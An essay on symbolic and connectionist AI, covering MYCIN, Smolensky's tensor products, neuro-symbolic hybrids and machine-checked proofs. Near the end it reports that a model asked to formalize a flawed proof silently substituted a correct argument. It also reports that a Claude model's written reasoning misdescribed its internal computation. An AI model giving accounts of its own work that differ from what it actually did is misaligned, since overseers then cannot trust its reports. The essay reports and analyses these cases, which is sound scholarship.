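MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree of its goals. Each entry showed which rules it had tried for a goal, whether they had succeeded and, if not, why they had failed. Programmers wrote the rules with a library of about 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English. The explanation was therefore accurate in that the rule MYCIN printed was the one it was using, rather than a plausible account produced afterwards.

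### What the rules left out

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that when he joined the project in 1975, he understood every word of a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children but could not see why it was correct. The rule is correct because tetracycline builds up in developing bones and can permanently discolor a child's teeth. The program did not contain this explanation, so a doctor could not get it by typing WHY.

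The steroids rule had the same gap, and Clancey's 1982 report sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. The first was support, the causes and social facts that justify a rule. The second was structure, the relations between concepts. For example, nothing in MYCIN explicitly stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The third was strategy, the reasons for considering one thing before another. Some rules, for instance, checked whether the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism. The rule writers had assumed that children are not alcoholics, but they put only the order of the two conditions in the program.

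The experts had not deliberately held anything back. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors often could not, or took a long time to give a tentative reason. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule in full soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept, such as the idea that a drug should not have harmful side effects. He described a program that restated the evidence in 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defenses are weak.

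This improvement came from adding more symbols. But by 1993 Clancey thought that whether a program is transparent depends on who uses it and what they know. He had once labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

### Brittleness and the cost of writing rules

Critics of symbolic programs often call them brittle, meaning that they fail badly in situations their programmers did not foresee. This is partly because the programs have rules without the reasons for them. A doctor who knows that children should not have tetracycline because it stains their teeth can break the rule if a child has a deadly infection that nothing else will cure. A program with only the rule can't make that judgment.

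Clancey tried building the reasons for rules into Neomycin, MYCIN's successor, and found that this can backfire. One of Neomycin's rules was to ask general questions before specific ones. This makes sense under certain conditions, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. If programmers replace the rule with these conditions, the program needs to know how common every finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It will also fail to use the rule in any suitable situation that the programmers forgot to include.

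Entering knowledge by hand was laborious for a similar reason. MYCIN's designers had wanted rules that were easy to change, but people who had not written them found them hard to modify. Between 1975 and 1977 the team put a lot of effort into different ways of representing several cultures taken from the same patient at different times. According to Clancey, the programmers had to invent new concepts and causal models, not just copy down what experts told them, and in that sense they were doing medical research.

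Defenders can reply that this is an argument against writing rules by hand, not against symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that some learning consists of forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence, and a symbol system could do that. The reply is logically sound, but symbolic AI still needed a learning method as widely useful as backpropagation, and the expert-system industry did not have one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had a stronger answer to the related complaint that brains cope with damage better than computers do. They argued that how well a machine copes with damage depends on how it physically stores and processes its symbols, not on whether it uses symbols.

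### Dreyfus on skill and context

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected a basic assumption of the symbolic view, that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information. He called this the psychological assumption. Beginners may follow rules, he argued, but experts mostly rely on intuition. A chess master, for example, sees a good move without searching through the alternatives. Dreyfus also argued that rules alone can't determine when they apply. If recognizing the right situation for a rule takes another rule, the second rule needs a third, and so on. He thought people avoid this regress because they already have a sense of the situation they are in.

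Fodor and Pylyshyn answer the first part well, although they were replying to connectionists, not Dreyfus. Symbolic theories do not require explicit rules. A machine's whole program can be built into its wiring, as long as the expressions it works on are explicit and structured. They insist that some rules must be built in, for much the same reason Dreyfus gives. They cite Lewis Carroll's story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but demands an extra premise to justify each step, so the argument never reaches its conclusion. The chess master could therefore be manipulating symbols without consulting a rule or being aware of anything except the move.

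The problem of context is harder to answer, because a system with explicit expressions still has to determine which of them matter at the moment. Clancey's experience with Neomycin supports Dreyfus's view, even though Clancey was trying to make the symbolic approach work. But Dreyfus objects to formal rules as a description of skill, which does not show that computers can't have the skill. Neural networks running on ordinary computers have since learned to recognize faces and play Go at a very high level. Fodor and Pylyshyn listed Dreyfus and his brother Stuart among the unlikely admirers of connectionism.

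### How symbols get their meaning

A reader understands the symbols in the door rules, but it is less clear what makes them mean anything to a machine. In Newell and Simon's account, logicians first made progress by treating logic as a game with meaningless tokens, and early computer theorists treated strings of zeros and ones the same way. Designation became possible in 1956 with list processing, a programming technique in which one list can hold the address of another. The machine can follow the address, so the symbol gives it access to what the symbol stands for. Colleagues kept asking which list held the actual data and were surprised to hear that there were only symbols that led to other structures of symbols.

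That surprise is close to an objection that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If symbols connect only to other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them could be about a cow or a patient. MYCIN's symbol for "gram-negative" was connected to real bacteria only through a person who read the laboratory result and typed it in.

Newell and Simon's definition of designation offers a possible reply, because it requires a working link between the system and the object. A robot with a camera can meet this requirement if its symbol for a box changes when someone moves the box. Philosophers such as John Searle deny that this would be real understanding. Their objection is not a reason to prefer networks, however, since a language model trained only on text is linked to actual cows only through what people have written about cows.

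## The connectionist view: rules are approximate descriptions of networks

Connectionists could accept that people sometimes follow rules, such as the instructions for assembling furniture. They doubted that rules also produce what people do without instructions, such as understanding a sentence or recognizing a kitchen. Smolensky (1988) stated this view most fully in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He proposed that a network produces all of this behavior, and that the rules in a symbolic theory approximately describe what the network does. He presented this as a hypothesis, and thought nobody could properly test it for at least ten years.

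### Following rules and having a skill

Rules written in words suit science and law because many people can share them, check them and use them without much experience. Like Dreyfus, Smolensky thought that beginners apply such rules one at a time and experts mostly do not. Expert knowledge takes long experience to acquire, can't simply be passed on to others, and is not perfectly reliable. He saw no reason to assume that it consists of the same kind of rules, applied unconsciously.

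Symbolic researchers had usually made that assumption. According to Smolensky, connectionists gave it up because symbolic programs were brittle, common sense seemed impractical to write down, and the approach had revealed almost nothing about how brains store knowledge. The builders of expert systems had run into the first two problems themselves.

### Between concepts and neurons

A symbolic program might have one symbol for coffee. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, a pattern of activation over many units stands for coffee, and a single unit stands for something finer than an everyday concept. In a network that learned the past tense of English verbs, for example, one feature was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which describes how the mouth forms three sounds in a row.

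These units are not meant to be nerve cells. A nerve cell has a position in the brain and sends pulses to distant cells, while a unit has no position and passes on a number. Smolensky therefore placed his descriptions at a level between concepts and neurons. He called this level "subconceptual" and the approach "subsymbolic", but later writers often use "subsymbolic" for the level too.

Smolensky used an example from a 1984 debate to show what happens to a concept at this level. Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's pattern for coffee by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without it. When Smolensky tried this with some simple features, he was left with a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, a flat top, and curved sides and bottom, touching porcelain. But coffee has curved sides and touches porcelain only when it is in a cup. Starting from a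 can of coffee would give a different pattern.

So the network represents coffee with a family of patterns, similar enough for it to process them in similar ways. Context changes the pattern itself, whereas in a symbolic expression the symbol for coffee stays the same and the context consists of the symbols around it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle that a word contributes the same meaning to every sentence would then be only roughly true.

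### Many soft constraints

A program with the rule "if p, then q" can conclude q from p without using any other rule. In a network, a positive connection from unit a to unit b means that b should be active when a is, but other connections can outweigh this one. Smolensky called each connection a soft constraint, and conclusions follow only from the whole set of constraints.

He measured how well a state of the network satisfies its constraints with a quantity called harmony. In a simple version, where each unit is on (1) or off (0), it is

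H = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of connected units, w is the weight between them, and each a is an activation. Take three units for features of a room, with invented weights of +2 between "ceiling" and "fireplace" and −3 between "oven" and "fireplace". If one knows only that the room has a ceiling, the best state has the fireplace on and the oven off, with H = 2. If one then learns that the room has an oven, keeping the fireplace on gives H = 2 − 3 = −1, while turning it off gives 0, so the network turns the fireplace off. An extra fact has overturned a conclusion, which can't happen in ordinary logic. Symbolic programs can be made to do this too, as a commentator on Smolensky's article pointed out, but a network needs no extra machinery to do it.

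Rumelhart, Smolensky and two colleagues had built a larger network of this kind in 1986. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, and set the weights from the statistics of the answers. When they switched on the units for "ceiling" and "oven", the network settled into a state that included a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. No unit stood for "kitchen"; the typical kitchen was a peak in harmony, a combination of features that fitted together better than similar combinations.

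Another model shows how soft constraints can look like hard rules. Mary Riley and Smolensky built a network that answered questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if someone increases a resistance. Some of its units represented whether each quantity had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others represented combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reached the right answer, as if Ohm's law had been programmed into it. It also settled parts of the answer in roughly the order in which a symbolic program would derive them.

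When given too little time or contradictory information, the network satisfied as many constraints as it could. In Smolensky's words, "The system can violate Ohm's Law if it has to". A symbolic program in the same position may deduce nothing, or anything at all. The network is good evidence that soft constraints can produce rule-like behavior. But its designers put in the allowed combinations by hand, so it is no evidence that a network would learn the right constraints by itself.

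### The comparison with physics

Smolensky thought that symbolic theories relate to networks as Newtonian mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. Newtonian mechanics treats a billiard ball as a rigid body with an exact position and speed. According to modern physics, no such body exists, but modern physics also explains why Newton's laws work so well for large, slow objects.

On this comparison, the exact laws of thought are the equations for units and weights, and rules are accurate only as far as they follow from those equations. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, a Lisp program describes exactly what the machine will do, so nobody needs to know about the circuits to predict the result. Smolensky called that relation implementation. Fodor and Pylyshyn were happy to accept networks as implementations of a symbol system, but for Smolensky this would have been "a genuine defeat". He wanted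 a relation he called refinement, in which the lower-level theory shows when the higher-level one is nearly right and where it fails.

Newton's laws become more accurate as masses become very large and speeds very small. Smolensky listed similar limits for networks. Rules describe a network more exactly when it has more time to settle, more units or stronger connections, and less overlap between the patterns in its memory. A symbolic program should describe a person consciously working through instructions quite precisely, but intuition only roughly.

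He still considered symbolic theories useful. He thought their approximate explanations were the only ones anyone could give for most of what happens within their range. He therefore disagreed with those who expected networks to do away with beliefs and other everyday mental states.

The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued in a commentary printed with the article that this middle position is unstable. If the parts of a symbolic expression affect what happens inside the network, the network implements a symbol system. If they don't, the symbolic theory gets the inputs and outputs right, but its account of what happens in between is false. Smolensky replied that they had left out approximate explanation. The patterns for coffee in different contexts are not identical, but the network treats them alike because they are similar, so "coffee" helps explain the network's behavior.

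Smolensky's reply shows that the position is coherent, but whether it is true depends on the mathematics, which did not fully support his comparison with physics. Physicists can derive Newton's laws as a limiting case, and Smolensky could do something similar for the circuit network, but he had no general derivation for language or reasoning.

He was open about this. One of his doubts was that such networks are "quite difficult to analyze" in the general terms that a theory of people's abilities needs. He also imagined asking a physicist where 20 particular particles will go in a gas of 10,000, each with a different mass, with 500,000 different forces between them. The physicist would probably assume equal masses and random forces, work out some averages, and recommend a computer for the rest. But a network's knowledge lies in the differences between its weights, so averaging them would remove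 what needs to be explained. Large-scale laws may still exist for networks, but they can't come from treating all the connections as alike.

### Storing a sentence as a sum

Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why a mind that can represent "Ann sees Bill" can also represent "Bill sees Ann". A network could have one group of units for whoever sees and another for whoever is seen, and put a name's pattern in each. But the number of groups is then fixed, and similar roles are not represented in similar ways. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a method that represents roles, like names, as patterns spread over many units. He had begun the work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

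The method gives a list of numbers to each role and to each filler, the thing that occupies the role. Let r1 = (0.6, 0.8) be the role of the one who sees and r2 = (0.8, −0.6) the role of the one seen. Let Ann = (1, 1) and Bill = (1, −1). The verb is the same throughout, so we can leave it out for now.

To put Ann in the first role, multiply each of Ann's numbers by each number in r1. This gives four products, arranged in two rows, which are the activations of four units. Mathematicians call this grid a tensor product. Do the same for Bill and the second role, then add the two grids together, number by number:

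| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann as the one who sees | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Bill as the one seen | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| **"Ann sees Bill" (the sum)** | **(1.4, 0.2)** | **(−0.2, 1.4)** |
| Bill as the one who sees | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Ann as the one seen | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| **"Bill sees Ann" (the sum)** | **(1.4, 0.2)** | **(0.2, −1.4)** |

To find out who sees in the first sentence, multiply each row of its sum by r1:

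- 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1
- −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1

The answer is (1, 1), which is Ann. Multiplying by r2 gives (1, −1), which is Bill. In the swapped sentence, multiplying by r1 gives (1, −1) and by r2 gives (1, 1), so Bill sees Ann.

This works because r1 multiplied by itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while r1 multiplied by r2 is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Multiplying by r1 therefore keeps the filler of r1 whole and cancels the filler of r2. Roles whose product is 0 are called orthogonal. Smolensky points out in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that roles that aren't orthogonal also work, as long as none of them is a mixture of the others, but recovering a filler then requires multiplying by a different set of numbers.

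No single number in either grid stands for Ann, and the first row is the same in both sentences because both names begin with 1. A network with patterns for two names and two roles can still form all four sentences about who sees whom, and adding a name immediately extends the set, as in Goodale and Mascarenhas's small grammar.

Unlike a set of boxes, the memory fills up gradually. Suppose we add the verb, with the filler (0, 1) and the role (1, 0). With two numbers per role, only two roles can be fully separate, so the third must interfere. The second row of "Ann sees Bill" becomes (0.8, 1.4). Asking who sees now returns (1, 1.6), which is still closest to Ann, and asking who is seen returns (1, −0.2), which is still closest to Bill. But asking for the verb returns (1.4, 0.8), which is closer to Ann than to the verb. Adding a third number to each role would solve the problem.

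Larger structures take many more numbers to represent. To put one sentence inside another, the method can multiply by another role. With two numbers in each list, the grid of four numbers then becomes a block of eight, and the size doubles again with each further level of nesting.

Smolensky also showed that each operation for building or taking apart a tree of symbols stored in this way corresponds to a fixed multiplication of the whole pattern. He treated these operations as mathematical relations between patterns, not as steps the network must carry out one by one. In his view, a network that merely ran a symbolic program step by step might be faster and cope better with faulty hardware, but would be "just as brittle" as the original program.

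### Are the parts really there?

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin 1991, first published in 1990) argued that this does not answer the challenge. When a symbolic machine writes A&B, it also writes A, so A is physically present and can cause the next step. When a network holds the four numbers for "Ann sees Bill", it does not contain the pattern (1, 1). That constituent exists only in the mathematician's analysis, so it can't cause anything.

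Smolensky developed an answer over several years that separates causes from explanations. The causes are the activations and weights. The constituents belong to a higher-level description that explains why those activations and weights produce the right results. The philosopher Marcello Guarini also defended this two-level picture in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*.

The grid suggests a stronger answer. If a later part of the network uses weights of 0.6 and 0.8 to pick out whoever is seeing, we can replace Ann with Bill in that role by leaving the first row unchanged and adding (−1.2, −1.6) to the second. The later part then receives Bill instead of Ann, while whoever is seen stays the same. If a cause is something we can change to change the result, the representation of Ann was a cause, even though it was spread over four numbers.

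This works only if something in the network reads the grid that way. The same four numbers are also the sum of many other pairs of products. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the fillers would be (1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 1.4), which are not anyone's name. Nothing in the grid makes Ann and Bill the right way to divide it, so whether the constituents are real depends on the connections leading out of the grid, which a researcher would have to examine.

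Fodor and McLaughlin also again demanded an explanation of why minds have to be systematic. This is harder to provide, because although Smolensky showed how to build a network with reusable parts, a connectionist can just as easily build one without them. In a simulation study, Phillips and Halford found that tensor networks generalized from structure as well as people did, but two common types of network did not. This supports Smolensky's method, but it also suggests that being a network is not what makes a mind systematic.

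Neither side persuaded the other. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major supporter of the symbolic view had yet conceded in print that a connectionist had met the challenge. McLaughlin was still defending the challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

### What the networks could not yet express

John McCarthy raised a more practical objection in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), asking how easily researchers could add knowledge to a network. Each input to the room network describes features of a single room, such as having an oven. But a butler's pantry is defined by its position between the kitchen and the dining room, which a list of its own contents can't express. McCarthy thought the researchers might have to discard the network and build another to recognize one.

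Smolensky agreed that this fairly described the networks of the time. Researchers gave them only what they needed for one task, and had to start again for even a slightly harder one. He attributed this to the field's immaturity. Units that respond to a combination of a role and a filler, as in the tensor method, can represent relations, and one could train a network on whole houses instead of separate rooms.

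The printed version of McCarthy's commentary adds an example of learning from instructions. NETtalk, a network with about 20,000 weights, learned to pronounce written English through long training. But an English speaker who is told that Q in Chinese names sounds like "ch" and X like "sh" can use this at once. McCarthy argued that this surely doesn't happen by instantly adjusting thousands of connections in the brain.

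Smolensky suggested that the speaker stores the new rule separately, in the part of the network that handles conscious instructions. Letter sequences beginning with Q or X are so odd in English that the fast reading network fails to settle on a sound, which gives the slower rule time to act. With practice, the reading network adjusts and the rule is no longer needed. This account predicts that readers will at first be aware of using the rule and that distraction will interfere with it. It also predicts more mistakes if the rule is about letters such as T and K, for which the reading network already readily settles on a sound.

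He admitted that no one yet knew how the network could store a rule after hearing it once. Today's language models can use a rule like McCarthy's as soon as it appears in the prompt, with no change to their weights, because the prompt affects the activations. McCarthy was right about the networks of 1987, but the limit his examples showed was not permanent.

### Explaining a network by its path

If the exact laws of a network are equations for thousands of numbers, it is not obvious what an explanation should look like. In *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, Van Gelder (1991) proposed explaining a network the way physicists explain a pendulum. Two numbers, the position and speed of the bob, fix the pendulum's state at any moment. One can draw each state as a point, and the swinging as a path through these points. Understanding the pendulum means knowing what these paths look like and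 where they lead.

He contrasted this with explaining a machine by its parts. A mechanic explains a car engine by describing what the carburetor and cylinders do and how they work together. A dynamical explanation would instead follow quantities such as temperature, pressure and revolutions per minute, and show how a change in one affects the others. These quantities are not parts that can be removed from the engine, as the carburetor can.

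A network's state is the list of all its activations, so a network with 100 units moves through a space of 100 dimensions. Some networks always settle into one of several resting states. We can explain why such a network settled into a particular state by showing that it started in that state's basin of attraction, the region from which every path leads to that state. The harmony peaks in the room network are resting states of this kind, and the typical kitchen is one of them.

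Van Gelder's most interesting case is a set of networks that Jeff Elman trained to predict the next word of a sentence. Elman used a statistical method to pick two of the many dimensions in which the hidden units varied, and plotted the network's path through them as each word came in. The path depended on the structure of the sentence so far, which helped explain how the network could predict the next word in a complicated sentence. Van Gelder thought a collection of such pictures gave at least a glimmer of understanding.

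He acknowledged that one might also want to know why a network follows these paths and not others, and that the answer would probably refer to its parts. But he held that the dynamical explanation is good even if nobody can give that answer. That is reasonable for a pendulum, whose state is only two numbers. Elman's pictures, however, leave out most of the network's dimensions, and the two that vary most need not be the ones that matter. The paths of two sentences can be far apart in a direction that has no effect on the output, or close together in a direction that determines the next word.

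## The hybrid view: networks need explicit symbols beside them

Fodor and Pylyshyn would accept a network as the hardware that runs a symbol system, and Smolensky accepted rules as approximate descriptions of a network. Other researchers want a machine in which a network learns from messy data alongside a separate symbolic program that reasons exactly. They call this a neuro-symbolic system.

### The case for joining them

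The best-known advocate is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Browning and LeCun describe his position in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* before arguing against it. Symbolic reasoning has to be precise, because even moving the brackets can change an answer; (3 − 2) − 1 is 0, but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. A program with the right rules gets every such sum right, while a network trained on examples may only get close. Marcus thinks the same kind of symbol manipulation underlies language, reasoning about causes and keeping track of an object over time. He therefore recommends adding a hand-built module for manipulating symbols to a network that recognizes patterns.

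Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, two computer scientists who call neuro-symbolic AI the "third wave" of the field, argue more from engineering. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) draws on their work to list the weaknesses of each school. Symbolic rules are brittle and hard to learn from data, and searching through their consequences soon takes too long. Networks need a lot of data, often do badly on cases unlike their training examples, and are hard to explain. Each school is strong roughly where the other is weak, so combining them looks attractive.

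Some results support the hybrid view. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, built a system in which a network identifies the objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Mao says a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system needs a tenth of that, and reaches 92% with only 7,000 examples. However, the task suits the design unusually well because the questions have a clear logical structure.

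Joffe and Eliasmith had less success on a harder test. Their system binds roles to fillers much as Smolensky's tensor product does, but the result is no longer than the lists of numbers that went into it, so nested structures don't grow. Keeping the length fixed makes the stored items noisy, so the system replaces each one with the closest item it knows. It scored 3.0% on the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles about colored grids on which people score about 85%. Nearly a year earlier, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason in text, had scored about 76% on another set of these puzzles.

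### What passes between the parts

In one common design, the network passes proposals to a symbolic program, which checks them or works out what follows. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves Olympiad geometry problems this way. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, the network suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof invalid, because only the engine adds steps to it.

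Such guarantees cover only what happens after the network passes its output to the program. If Mao's network mistakes a rubber ball for a glass one, the program will reason correctly from a false premise. Translation into symbols can go wrong in the same way. Marcus and Doug Lenat asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate an English question into the logical language of Cyc, Lenat's huge database of common sense. Scientific American reports that the output looked right at first but implied that "the thing that is touching the blue object is the date".

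A second design uses rules during training. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 0.9 for "pigeon" and 0.6 for "bird". Every pigeon is a bird, so the scores don't fit together. One simple measure of the violation is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. Training then reduces

total error = ordinary error + λ × violation

where λ sets how much the rule counts. All that reaches the network is a number that changes its weights, so it may still break the rule after training. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, point out that only building the rule into the network's structure can guarantee that it holds. An engineer could, for example, set the final score for "bird" to whichever of the two scores is higher. Either method can make the network less accurate if the rule is wrong, as "all birds fly" would be for penguins. Even a network that always obeys the pigeon rule remains unexplained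 in one respect, since the rule doesn't reveal how it recognizes a pigeon.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

In a third design, researchers leave the network as it is and look for rules that describe its behavior. One way is to run a network that predicts heart disease on the records of thousands of patients, then fit a decision tree to its predictions. One path through the tree might classify patients with cholesterol above 240 and blood pressure above 140 as high risk. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. It differs from accuracy, because a tree that perfectly copies a bad network has perfect fidelity.

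Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies, published between 2017 and mid-2025, that used symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. They found that 79 extracted rules or trees from networks, 71 used rules in training, and 123 were hybrids that used symbols while producing an answer. For tabular data such as medical or credit records, extraction often gave short rule lists or small trees that closely matched the network's outputs. For images, the rules were either too numerous to read or covered only a narrow range of cases.

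A decision tree is hard to match to a network partly because the network's output usually changes smoothly, while the tree's rules have sharp boundaries. The network may give almost the same risk to patients with cholesterol of 239 and 241, but the tree can put them in different groups. Adding branches improves the match but makes the tree harder to read. Small changes in the data can also produce a very different tree, and a tree that matches the network on one hospital's patients may not match it on another's. Few of the studies tested whether people understood the rules.

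D'Avila Garcez and his co-authors proposed in 2001 that extracted rules should at least be sound, meaning that whatever they state is true of the network, even if they leave out some of its behavior. This is a sensible standard for behavior, but it doesn't show how the network works. The three rules for the doors match the door network in all four cases, so their fidelity is 100%, but the network counts open doors and the rules do not. Such rules may be enough for a doctor who wants to predict what a network will decide, but an engineer who wants to know which part to repair also needs to know how the network reaches its decision.

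Researchers seem to have become less interested in extraction relative to the alternatives. The review includes 37 extraction studies from 2020 to 2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025, while the number of hybrid studies rose from 46 to 69.

### The "bitter lesson" and learned symbols

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually do better. He named two such methods, search and learning. In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.

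Cyc is the kind of project Sutton had in mind. Lenat started it in 1984, and it now has more than 25 million hand-built statements, such as "people love their children", which isn't always true. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the journal Nature that turning common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea. Sutton told the journal that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

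Sutton's evidence in "The Bitter Lesson" is against hand-written knowledge, not symbols in general. Searching a tree of possible moves was one of the main methods of symbolic AI, and Stockfish, the best chess program in 2025, combined this kind of search with a neural network. People also wrote the rules of chess into these programs by hand, but those rules are exact and complete, so more data would not improve them. The bitter lesson applies much better to rules that are only roughly true.

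Browning, a philosopher, and LeCun object instead to the hand-built symbolic module in Marcus's proposal. They agree that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but they think it can learn to do so. On their account, people invented words, maps and numerals to coordinate with one another, and learn to reason silently in symbols by using them in public. A network could learn this skill from examples too. A hand-built module would then be a bottleneck, and backpropagation couldn't train through it because its output jumps from one symbol to another instead of varying smoothly.

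The point about training is weaker than it looks. A network can learn when to use a calculator by being rewarded for correct final answers, without computing a slope through the calculator. Browning and LeCun's larger argument has held up better. When they wrote, an image generator asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel sometimes drew a pink beagle. Marcus took such errors as proof that the system did not understand how the parts of a sentence fit together and could not learn to with further training. Browning and LeCun called them hurdles, and language models have since gone from struggling with arithmetic to proving new theorems.

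### Do tools vindicate either side?

Language models now often write a program, run it and use the result. An early example was PAL, which turned a problem in ordinary language into Python code, ran the code to solve it, and put the answer back into words. This looks like a hybrid system. The computer scientist Henry Kautz lists six neuro-symbolic designs in a classification that Stan and colleagues use, and one of them is a network that calls a symbolic reasoner when needed. Another is a network that takes symbols in and puts symbols out, which covers every language model. If the label "neuro-symbolic" is that broad, applying it to a system can't settle whether networks need explicit symbols beside them.

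The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that tool use supports the connectionist view. A 1986 chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* had argued that people are good at seeing patterns and poor at logic, so they write symbols down and work through a hard problem in easy steps. On this view, a language model that runs a program is like a mathematician using pencil and paper, and the intelligence is in deciding what to write.

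The essay supports this with two results from the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's 2024 system used a language model to guide a search for proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It reached the silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first. The 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. Reasoning inside a formal language was therefore not necessary, though removing it may not have caused the improvement, since the underlying models had also had a year to get better.

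Marcus was right that exact programs make a system more reliable, and developers routinely supply them, but he was wrong that networks could not progress much further without a built-in symbol module. The models learned when to use a tool and what input to give it, as Browning and LeCun would expect. Tool use can't show whether the models also developed something like symbols internally.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

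Mathematics is a good place to test the hybrid view, because a symbolic program can check a proof regardless of where it came from. In Lean, a small program checks that each step follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules.

General-purpose language models made much of the progress in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its Astra model. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. Lean therefore confirmed arguments that the network had already produced, which fits the connectionist picture of symbols as an outside tool. The confirmation also gave mathematicians the kind of guarantee that Marcus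 and d'Avila Garcez wanted from symbols.

On October 6 OpenAI released more than 370 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution is too hard to find, such as splitting a network of people into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. It implies that for many of these problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation is as hard as solving a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

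The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean version but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the proof introduces a strange new code, built recursively, and that the paper was impossible to read without help from an AI.

A checked proof shows why a theorem is true by giving every step from the axioms to the conclusion, but mathematicians usually want more than that. One of the August results concerns games for two players who share entangled quantum particles. It shows that if the players can't always win a single round, their chance of winning every round when many are played at once falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Yuen, who proved a weaker version in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he presumes the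 new proof is correct and might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he still would not know why anyone would think of trying this approach, or what else it could prove.

OpenAI had also published the model's narration of its thinking. Yuen found it "interesting but opaque" because it stated the problem and then went straight to the key idea. Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN's rules, which let the program cite a step but not justify choosing it. The network must have computed something that led to the idea, but neither the proof nor the narration shows what it was.

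The Lean version can even differ from the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem through a different argument from the one the model was supposed to translate.

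Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that readers can't rely on the code to confirm each argument in the paper.

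Someone also has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains a library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this takes human experts. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a conjecture is short. At the time, about 42% of the October papers had Lean versions.

Explanations of the proofs can improve quickly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. A reader could learn from it exactly why the theorem holds without learning anything about how the first model found the proof.

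### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a form that resembles a symbolic trace, with premises, steps and a conclusion. MYCIN printed the rule it was applying, whereas a language model generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and may leave out things that influenced the answer. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a Claude model explained its addition as carrying the one, although its internal circuit worked differently.

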